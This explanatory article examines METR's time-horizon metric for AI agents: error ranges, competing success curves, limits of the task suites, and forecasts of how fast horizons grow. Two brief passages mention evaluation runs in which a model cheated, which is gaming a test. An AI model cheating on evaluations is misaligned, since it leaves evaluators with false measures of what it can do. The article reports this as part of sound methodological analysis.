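METR calculates the error range of a horizon with a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result could vary by chance by repeatedly resampling the collected data. It first draws as many task families as the suite contains, at random and with repeats allowed. It then draws tasks within each family, and runs within each task, in the same way. Finally, it recalculates the weights, fits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons make up the 95% confidence interval.

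Drawing families first matters because tasks in a family tend to succeed or fail together. If METR drew tasks individually, 16 crosswords would count as 16 independent pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

METR reports a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. That is, METR estimates that the agent succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person five hours and 20 minutes. With a different selection of similar tasks, the estimate could easily have been as low as two hours and 50 minutes or as high as 12 hours and nine minutes. The interval doesn't mean that the agent's ability varies from day to day, or that it is reliable on tasks of up to 12 hours. METR published these figures before it removed the penalty on steep slopes, so they are probably a little too high.

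The earlier estimate for Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the METR paper, writes in the note on limitations that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Comparisons between models are more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model gets too long a horizon, so much of the error cancels when METR compares two models. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two models are equally capable. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

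The interval reflects only random variation in which task families, tasks and runs were sampled. It treats the human times as exact, although ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that this makes little difference to its width. It also assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape. In METR's tests, other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

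### A constant risk of failure

The logistic formula describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that comes with an explanation. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the agent has to get all of them right, and each step carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake. The chance of success then shrinks by the same factor with every step:

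P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life, measured in human time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and a 25% chance of completing 138. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

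The formula has no slope to estimate, so it predicts fixed ratios between an agent's horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the estimates were.

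Other results fit less well. Kwa and colleagues report ratios from a sixth to a quarter, all below 0.32, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 is about a tenth. Errors in the human times may explain part of the difference, since METR expects these errors to bias 80% horizons downwards.

Ord pointed out that the human baseliners don't follow the formula. With their half-life of about an hour and a half, they should have succeeded at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, an arithmetic slip that understates the mismatch.) One explanation is that people are better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. Another is that the baseliners differed in skill, so the strongest of them kept the average up on long tasks.

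### A falling risk of failure

Gus Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate by fitting a more general formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, the hazard rate (the risk of failure in the next minute of human time) falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for people. Because of these results, Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

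The three formulas can agree on a 50% horizon and disagree about nearly everything else. For an agent with a horizon of two hours, they predict the following:

| | Logistic (β = 0.96) | Constant hazard rate | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 hour | 66% | 71% | 63% |
| Success at 16 hours | 12% | 0.4% | 9% |
| 80% horizon | 28 minutes | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1 minute | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |

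The data can't settle which of the two more flexible curves is right. Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves on 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he says it isn't clear which to use.

Hamilton's result could reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks rather than agents becoming more reliable after the early part of a task. The data record whether each run passed but not when it went wrong, so Hamilton and Ord infer the falling risk by comparing short tasks with long ones. A mixture would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, but its half-life is eight hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It succeeds at 58% of one-hour tasks on average. Squaring this gives 34% for two-hour tasks,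 but the agent actually succeeds at 45% of them, because it still succeeds at most of the easy ones. The risk therefore appears to fall over time in the averages, even though it is constant on every task.

Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and it is more likely given Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in most sets of runs, either every run passes or every run fails. If tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty, those differences probably explain at least some of the apparent fall in risk. The lower k for people could have a similar cause, since the human results also combine people with different levels of skill.

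How much supervision helps an agent depends on why the agent fails. If small errors accumulate at a steady rate, a person can help by dividing a long job into short pieces and checking each one. If the agent can't do a certain kind of task, checking more often will reveal the failure sooner but won't make the agent succeed. METR's pass-or-fail results don't show how common each kind of failure is.

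### When ten times longer isn't much harder

All the formulas so far assume that a task's difficulty rises smoothly with its length. Nguyen and Fithian found the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes by dropping this assumption and letting the data determine the relationship:

P(success) = σ(α − β f(log t))

Here α is the agent's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of pieces joined end to end, and the only restriction on its shape is that difficulty cannot fall as tasks get longer. All 26 AI systems share the same f, so all their results help determine it.

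In a second version, based on item response theory, each task also has its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than f predicts from its length. This version accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and between repeated runs of the same task. Repeated runs tend to have the same result, so six identical results count for less than six independent ones.

To test whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions did better than the logistic formula with a common slope on all 12 accuracy measures. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall improvement came mainly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

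The flat stretch of the success curve matters most for agents that pass about half of the two-minute tasks. These agents also pass nearly half of the 30-minute tasks, so their curves are almost level where they cross 50%, and a small change in results can move the crossing point a long way. For some of them, the new estimates of the 50% horizon fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch doesn't undermine horizons of several hours, but it does affect comparisons with earlier models. If one agent's horizon is 60 times another's, part of that factor may come from crossing the flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder.

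Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with α, the ability score from their second version, rescaled to fit the same chart. METR's horizons matched α almost perfectly, and more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

Difficulty also may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, where the tasks end. Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or unusually steep stretch could appear there. An agent's horizon could rise sharply after a modest improvement if the stretch were flat, or stall while the agent kept getting better if it were steep.

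### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

When mistakes have serious consequences, an employer would rather know how long a task the agent completes 99% of the time. For Opus 4.6, the logistic formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds with the model's own slope, and about two minutes with the slope that METR fitted to all models together. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons about a twentieth as long as the logistic one. These figures are all extrapolations rather than measurements. The results barely constrain the curve in this range, so the answer depends mostly on which curve one chooses.

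METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than TH1.1 has in total. Even then, an agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail only about three of the 300, and one with a rate of 98% about six, so a few unlucky runs could make the two agents hard to tell apart. Many of the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on.

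Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost flawless tasks. If 2% of them had an ambiguous description or a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent might score only 98% at every length. Its measured 99% horizon would then be zero, as would every other agent's. METR revised or removed 68 of its 170 original tasks when it moved to TH1.1, so its tasks are far from that standard.

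## Judging claims of 12 to 24 hours

METR is short of tasks for measuring 50% horizons of 12 hours or more, a range the best agents reached in 2026. TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and none over 30 hours. A claim that an agent can do "12 hours" or "24 hours" of human work therefore rests on a few dozen tasks and some extrapolation.

### From 14.5 hours to 12

When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its web page on 20 February 2026, it estimated the agent's 50% horizon at about 14 hours and 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. On 3 March METR removed the mistaken penalty on steep slopes from its calculation and re-estimated both horizons from the same results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the corrected 50% horizon as 11 hours and 59 minutes, which is 17% lower. The 80% horizon rose to about 70 minutes.

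The correction shortened the time horizons of strong models and lengthened those of weak ones. The penalty had made every curve too shallow. A strong model's curve crosses 50% at a length longer than most of the tasks, so a curve that falls too slowly crosses too late and makes the horizon too long. A weak model's curve crosses 50% at a length shorter than most of the tasks, so the same error made its horizon too short.

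Twelve hours is still one of the higher figures that METR could reasonably have published. In the same note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon with the SIMEX adjustment for errors in the human times, with and without the tasks that are publicly available:

| Calculation | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, no adjustment | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
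| One slope for all models, adjusted | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull curve, adjusted | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

After the adjustment, the choice of curve makes little difference. But the adjustment is rough, and counting people's failed attempts would raise the figures again. On balance, 12 hours looks somewhat high for Opus 4.6, but not absurd.

A larger uncertainty is whose working speed the hours are based on. By ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for differences between skilled people, a 12-hour task could take anywhere from about five to 28 hours. Two people could therefore agree about what Opus 4.6 can do and still disagree about whether to call it 12 hours of work or 24.

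### Telling 12 hours from 24

Even if everyone agreed on the human times, TH1.1 has too few long tasks to separate a 12-hour horizon from a 24-hour one. The slope of an agent's curve follows from its two published horizons:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

METR's February figures for Opus 4.6 were 870 minutes and 63 minutes, which give a slope of 0.53. The corrected figures give about 0.6. If a task is twice as long as the agent's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

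P = 1 / (1 + 2^β)

Doubling the length of the task lowers the predicted success rate by only nine or ten percentage points, from 50% to 41% with the first slope and 40% with the second.

Now suppose that two agents both have a slope of 0.6, but one has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and the other a horizon of 24. The logistic curve predicts these success rates:

| Human time | 12-hour horizon | 24-hour horizon | Difference |
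|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 87% | 5 points |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% | 9 points |
| 8 hours | 56% | 66% | 10 points |
| 16 hours | 46% | 56% | 10 points |
| 30 hours | 37% | 47% | 10 points |

On the 31 long tasks, the second agent should pass about three more than the first. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size. For an agent that passes about half of its tasks, the standard error of the success rate is

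√(0.5 × 0.5 / 31) = 0.09

or nine percentage points. (The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate on an unlimited supply of similar tasks.) The six runs of each task barely reduce it, because an agent's runs of the same task usually all pass or all fail. METR would need about 100 unrelated long tasks to make the ten-point difference twice as large as the standard error.

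Shorter tasks help somewhat, because TH1.1 has far more of them and a five-point difference on one-hour tasks is detectable with enough tasks. But METR would then be inferring an agent's performance on 24-hour tasks from its failure rate on one-hour tasks. That works only if the curve has the right shape, and a few failures on trivial tasks are enough to distort the curve.

A comparison of two agents' horizons is more precise than the estimate of either one. A reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* defends METR's chart on this ground, but accepts that METR can't accurately measure Opus 4.6's real horizon.

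### Why the error range stretches upwards

Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That range runs from less than half the 12-hour estimate to more than five times it.

METR calculates this interval by resampling the tasks. Some samples contain more of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, and the curve then crosses 50% at around five or six hours, where METR has both shorter and longer tasks. Other samples contain more of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 passes. In those samples, the agent may pass more than half of even the longest tasks, so the curve is still above 50% at 30 hours. The crossing point then lies beyond the last task, and its position depends only on the curve's slope.

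If the slope is 0.6, an agent that passes 55% of 30-hour tasks has a calculated horizon of 42 hours. The horizon is 59 hours at 60% and 84 hours at 65%, so each additional five points adds more hours than the last. For an agent that passes every task in the suite, no finite horizon fits best, because a longer one always fits slightly better.

As a suite approaches saturation, the crossing point falls beyond the longest task in more of the samples. The upper end of the interval then rises quickly, while the agent's failures on shorter tasks still limit the lower end. This is why the upper end for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11,400 hours when METR left out the runs in which the model cheated. For a model this close to the suite's limit, the lower end of the interval is more useful than the estimate.

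On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The longest tasks in the suite take 30 hours, which is less than one doubling above a 16-hour horizon. Over that range, the success rate of an agent with a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's falls by only about nine percentage points. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the suite covers almost four doublings above the horizon, enough for its success rate to fall below 20%.

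The 16-hour limit applies to the suite, not the agents. A TH1.1 estimate of 20 or 40 hours means that an agent has reached the top of the scale, and the difference between those two figures is not evidence of a doubling of ability. Mythos Preview's estimate belongs in this category, since METR added the notice when it added the model.

METR also says its page isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In May the page listed no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, so the longest horizon on it may not have belonged to the best agent available.

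### What Opus 4.6 did on the long tasks

The results on individual long tasks are informative without any curve. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and it solved four reliably. (Her count is lower than METR's 31 because it covers only software engineering and leaves out tasks of exactly eight hours, such as those in RE-Bench.)

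If "reliably" means in all six runs, then Opus 4.6 solved each of the other ten tasks in one to five runs, and its average success rate on the 19 tasks was between 30% and 65%. This range is consistent with a 12-hour horizon, but also with much shorter and longer ones.

14 out of 19 is the relevant figure for a user with a good automatic test and time for repeated runs, but the four matter more to someone who has to accept the first attempt. Most of the human times are estimates, so a few of these tasks may take people less than eight hours.

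Cotra also cites much larger projects that agents have completed, including a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) and a port of a large game. Each would take one person many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people had expected and than a 12-hour horizon would suggest. She thinks agents already have horizons of more than 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications.

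Such projects show that agents can sometimes do far more than their horizons suggest, but a handful of successes can't establish a horizon, because estimating one also requires counting the failures. The projects are also unusually easy to check. A compiler has to translate programs correctly, and the many existing C programs can serve as tests. An agent can keep running those tests and correcting its mistakes long after it would have gone wrong on a project with vaguer goals.

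### The suite of November 2026

METR needed longer tasks to measure beyond the 16-hour limit, and timing people on such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* compares the expense with that of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA cost about $100,000, which many academics found shocking in 2024. Timing people on 50 tasks of 32 hours each could cost ten times as much.

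METR published results from its new suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026. The suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. That wording suggests at least some human times in TH2 are estimates rather than measurements, as they were for most long tasks in TH1.1. METR also added more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgement and have no answer that a program can check.

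Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also compared the models with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually did as well or better. This direct comparison avoids some of the difficulties of measuring capability in hours, since it doesn't require fitting a curve or estimating how long a task should take.

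The 27-hour estimate is better supported than a similar estimate from TH1.1 would have been. If the suite contains enough tasks well above 27 hours, METR can observe the success rate falling below 50% instead of extrapolating to that point. Errors in the human times remain a problem, and the times for tasks that take several days may be even harder to estimate than those in TH1.1.

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February and the 27-hour horizon in November were measured on different task suites, TH1.1 and TH2, so they don't show that agents' horizons doubled. METR describes the TH2 tasks as harder. If a 12-hour task in TH2 is harder for agents than a 12-hour task in TH1.1, the same agent will have a shorter horizon on TH2, and the real improvement may have been larger than the two figures suggest.

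The same problem affects Cotra's forecasts. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. After the results for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. The 27-hour horizon on TH2 is very close to her January forecast. However, her new guess was for the kind of software tasks in METR's existing suite, and she doubted that METR could create enough longer ones to test it. TH2 differs enough from that suite that its results don't clearly refute her new guess.

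### A work week or 27 hours

Press reports of the November results gave a longer period than METR's 27 hours, which is about three and a half eight-hour days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

The "work week" could be a generous rounding of the 27 hours, or refer to the longest individual tasks that models have completed. It could also allow for meetings and interruptions, since many people do no more than 27 hours of concentrated work in a 40-hour week. In any case, the phrase doesn't include a success rate, so it can't contradict METR's figure. If TH2's curve is about as shallow as Opus 4.6's was on TH1.1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete around 44% of tasks that take up a person's 40-hour work week.

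The success rate matters much more than the choice between 27 hours and 40. The same agent's 80% horizon would be about 2.7 hours with a slope of 0.6, or about 5.2 hours with the steeper slope that METR's March analysis fitted to all models together. So an agent that can sometimes finish a week's work might fail at one in five tasks that take a person a morning.

Another figure of about 27 hours appeared in November, but it is for an 80% success rate rather than 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticises attempts to work out time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Forecasters estimate how index scores relate to METR's horizons, then use that relation to convert a new model's score into hours. Naam reports that this method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September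 2026. With the two slopes above, an agent with that horizon would have a 50% horizon of roughly 140 to 270 hours, or five to ten times what METR measured on TH2.

Naam argues that such extrapolations greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He compares the 26.7 hours with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Both figures are meant to give the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time, but they come from different kinds of work and different methods, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the extrapolation.

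### Whether longer projects are harder

Even with plenty of long tasks and accurate human times, hours might stop being a good measure of difficulty. Cotra argues that long projects tend to consist of shorter ones.

Debugging one failing test may take an hour, and several people can't usefully share the work because the right next step depends on everything the programmer has just tried. A simple browser game takes about a day and has recognisable parts, but the parts affect one another. Someone writing the rules of the game may discover that they need to know how the graphics work, so one person can probably finish it fastest. For a month-long project, such as an online shop, a team can write a design document, divide the work into tickets, and have one person build the checkout while another builds the inventory system. Projects that take several years of labour nearly always have to be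 divided this way.

Few year-long tasks seem to be a single piece of work, as finding a simple bug in an hour is. Cotra suggests that most large software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks, just as a school mathematics test of a hundred questions is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture might be an exception.

If this is right, an agent that can consistently complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Some agents would manage and divide up the work, others would do the parts, and all would keep detailed records so that no single agent had to remember the whole project. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more planning and documentation than a human team would tolerate.

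Difficulty would then stop rising with task length somewhere above a few dozen hours, as Fithian found it does between two and 30 minutes. A small improvement could raise an agent's calculated horizon from 80 hours to thousands.

Cotra herself thinks this probably won't fully work. People on well-organised projects still benefit from understanding the whole project, and much of that understanding is never written in the tickets. It might take two months to divide a six-month project so cleanly that workers with no wider knowledge could complete it. The hardest part of the project would then be another long task, which an agent with an 80-hour horizon couldn't necessarily do.

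METR's results give another reason for doubt. Suppose a 200-hour project consists of ten 20-hour parts and the agent's horizon is 20 hours. If each part has an independent 50% chance of success and nobody checks the parts along the way, the project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. With a reliable check after each part, the agent can retry the parts that fail and will need about 20 attempts in total. That assumes the agent can eventually complete every part, but METR's GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If the same is true of these parts, the chance that all ten are possible for the agent is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. Smaller parts would each be more likely to succeed, but there would be more of them to plan and fit together.

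The browser and the compiler are weak evidence for Cotra's argument. Agents with much shorter measured horizons completed them, but precise specifications and good tests also make a project easier for an agent without any division of labour. The TH2 results are evidence against the argument. METR included tasks far longer than a day, and the best public models had a 50% horizon of 27 hours, so success on those tasks does seem to keep falling with length. That doesn't rule out a range of lengths over which success on ordinary projects stops falling, because METR tries to exclude work that people could easily divide. At 100 hours or more, this exclusion may leave mainly unusual tasks, and an agent's success rate on them might be a poor guide to the large projects that companies have.

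A METR colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. The two are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours. For a project that is easy to divide, the team would need much less time than one person, and its time would better reflect how difficult the project is for a group of agents. Team time would be even harder to measure, because evaluators would have to pay and coordinate teams, and the result would depend on how well those teams worked together.

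### Questions to ask of a claim in hours

- At what success rate?
- Did anyone test the agent on tasks of that length, or did someone convert a different score into hours?
- How many tasks in the suite are near the claimed length, and how many are well above it?
- Did skilled people complete those tasks against the clock, or did an expert estimate the times?
- How did the evaluator count runs in which the agent cheated?
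- Would the claim still be interesting at the lower end of the error range?
- If the claim is about one impressive project, how many similar projects did the agent attempt, and how precise were its instructions?

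## Estimating how fast the hours are growing

METR estimates how fast time horizons are growing by plotting the horizons of leading models against their release dates. It usually states the pace as a doubling time, the calendar time it takes for the best models' horizon to double. METR's published estimate was about seven months in 2025 and 3.6 months in November 2026, but the two estimates cover different periods and tasks.

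### From a straight line to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

ln h = a + b × (release date)

Here h is a model's 50% horizon, and the release date is the day its developer first announced it. The slope, b, is the growth rate per day. If the points lie close to a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, which means it grows by the same factor in equal periods of time. The doubling time is ln 2 / b. For models from 2019 to early 2025, it was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

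The two ends of the chart give a rough check of the doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, which is 193 days per doubling. The fitted line also uses the models in between.

METR recalculated the doubling time for shorter periods when it released TH1.1, and Kinniment and colleagues published the latest figure with the TH2 results:

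| Models released | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | TH1 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | TH1 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Recent models, as of November 2026 | METR's largely software tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

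The November figure does not show the fastest growth in the table. Someone who extrapolated the 89-day trend in January 2026 would have expected faster growth than METR now reports.

### Errors that cancel

The slope is more trustworthy than any single horizon because slow baseliners or unusually easy tasks lengthen every model's horizon by a similar factor. On a logarithmic scale, this raises every point by about the same amount, so the slope and the doubling time barely change.

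An error of this kind still changes the date at which the trend reaches a given length. If all horizons were ten times too long, that date would be 3.3 doublings later, or about 23 months at the 207-day doubling time and 12 months at the latest one.

The choice of success rate makes little difference to the doubling time either. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for horizons measured at 80% success. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

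Errors in the human times cancel only if they affect short and long tasks alike. Suppose METR's times are right for short tasks but twice too long for long ones. At 131 days per doubling, two years of progress appear to contain 5.6 doublings, but one of those comes from the error, so the true doubling time is about 160 days.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger baseliners did the harder tasks. If they did, the bias would run in the opposite direction from this example. The newest models' true horizons would be longer than estimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

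### What does change the slope

The estimated doubling time depends considerably on the choice of tasks. TH1.1 cut the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131 because it lowered the horizons of old models such as GPT-4 and raised those of recent ones such as GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. The new figure lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this offers limited reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of theirs.

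For the whole period since 2019, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days with either task suite. This agreement is weak evidence, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1 and used their horizons from the earlier suite in both calculations.

On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect the gap comes from the benchmark's time estimates, which seem to be especially low for the easiest problems. Suppose models go from solving problems that take a contractor 20 minutes to solving ones that take 80, which is two doublings. If the benchmark lists the easier problems at five minutes and the harder ones correctly, the same improvement looks like four doublings, and the measured doubling time halves.

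The estimated growth rate depends about as much on the start date as on the tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to TH1.1 horizons and three other measures of progress, then tested how well each curve predicted later models from earlier ones. For the horizons, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise rate.

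A single line that begins in 2024 includes that jump in the steady growth, so it is too steep for forecasting. It is also based on fewer than 11 models, because TH1.1 had only 11 that were the best available at release, and some of those date from before 2024.

A few releases can therefore change the estimated doubling time. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. By January 2026, METR's figure for the two years together, on the original suite, was 109 days, shorter than either. Some of the difference may come from the method, but Opus 4.5 had also been released in the meantime, with a horizon more than twice GPT-5's.

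### Whether the axis has equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to reading AI capability off any of these curves, because no measure of capability has equal units. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. The steps on a maths test aren't equal in this way, and somebody who scores six out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than somebody who scores four. Without equal units, whether capability is growing exponentially depends on the scale one chooses.

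Lewis plots the share of METR's tasks that each model passes and gets a roughly straight line up to about 2024, then a steeper straight line. Each additional six percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the share of tasks passed appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

Treating hours as units of capability also leads to odd conclusions. Lewis gives 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suspects that the growth is exponential because the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for people. A model that improved steadily would then complete exponentially longer tasks.

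The speed-up of 2024 may also be partly an artefact. METR's suite combines very short tasks (SWAA) with longer ones (mostly HCAST), and the trend steepens at about the point where models move from one to the other. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration there. Lewis thinks something similar happened to the Epoch Capabilities Index when new reasoning benchmarks were added. His explanation is hard to rule out because reasoning models appeared at about the same time as those benchmarks. WeirdML, the only measure in Epoch AI's comparison that comes from a single benchmark, showed no acceleration, which fits Lewis's account. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, and the benchmark's rules give models little chance to use their newer skills.

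Hours do have equal units and a true zero, which is a good reply to part of the objection. It therefore makes sense to say that the horizon doubles every few months, whatever that implies about capability. Nguyen and Fithian dispute how METR converts difficulty into minutes, but not the exponential growth. They point out that METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the calculation doesn't force the points onto a line.

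*How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task than the last is almost bound to continue the trend. The formula may well explain why each extra success multiplies the horizon by a similar factor, but it can't explain why those successes came months apart rather than years.

Equal steps on METR's logarithmic scale also correspond almost exactly to equal gains in Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, and in their model each such gain multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Lewis accepts that a scale of this kind can have equal units, but objects that it measures how well models answer the test rather than the skill the test is supposed to reflect.

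Lewis comes closest to accepting hours as a measure of capability when discussing economic value. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an agent that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful, but Lewis finds that even usefulness is only loosely linked to task length.

The choice of axis has a practical effect on forecasts, because it influences which continuation looks natural. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to the TH1.1 results: exponential growth, two curves that can grow faster than that, and one that levels off. All four fitted the past about equally well. With plain exponential growth, the doubling time was 4.3 months, and the horizon reached one month in September 2028. With the fastest-growing curve, it got there in November 2027, and with the one that levels off, it almost never did. (The dates suggest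 that Moss counts all the 720 or so hours in a month, not just working hours.)

### From 27 hours to a working month

A projection needs a current horizon, a target and a doubling time:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. The best public models had a 50% horizon of 27 hours on TH2 in November 2026, so that horizon must double log₂(167 / 27), or 2.63, more times to reach a month. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a tenth of the 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for the best public models, their 80% horizon is about 2.7 hours and must double 5.95 times to reach a month.

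| Doubling time | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 21 months (August 2028) |
| 7 months | 18 months (June 2028) | 42 months (May 2030) |

The required success rate matters more here than the doubling time, and uncertainty about the starting point matters less. If the 27-hour figure were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates would move by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the faster pace and about eight at the slower one.

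All four dates assume a constant doubling time, but it may change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. It attributed most of the increase to AI systems doing AI research. If that feedback strengthens, even the 3.6-month projection could be too slow, but the pace could also fall again.

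### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2023, Richard Ngo estimated that one-hour AGI was a couple of years away. METR measured a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so his timing was about right by METR's standard, which is narrower and easier than his.

Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that the horizon would pass 167 hours, or one working month, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. So far, progress is ahead of their long-run trend. That trend, a doubling every 207 days, would have taken the horizon from o3's 110 minutes to about 13 hours by November 2026, less than half of what METR measured on harder tasks. Even if growth slowed to a doubling every seven months, the horizon would now reach a working month at the very beginning of their range.

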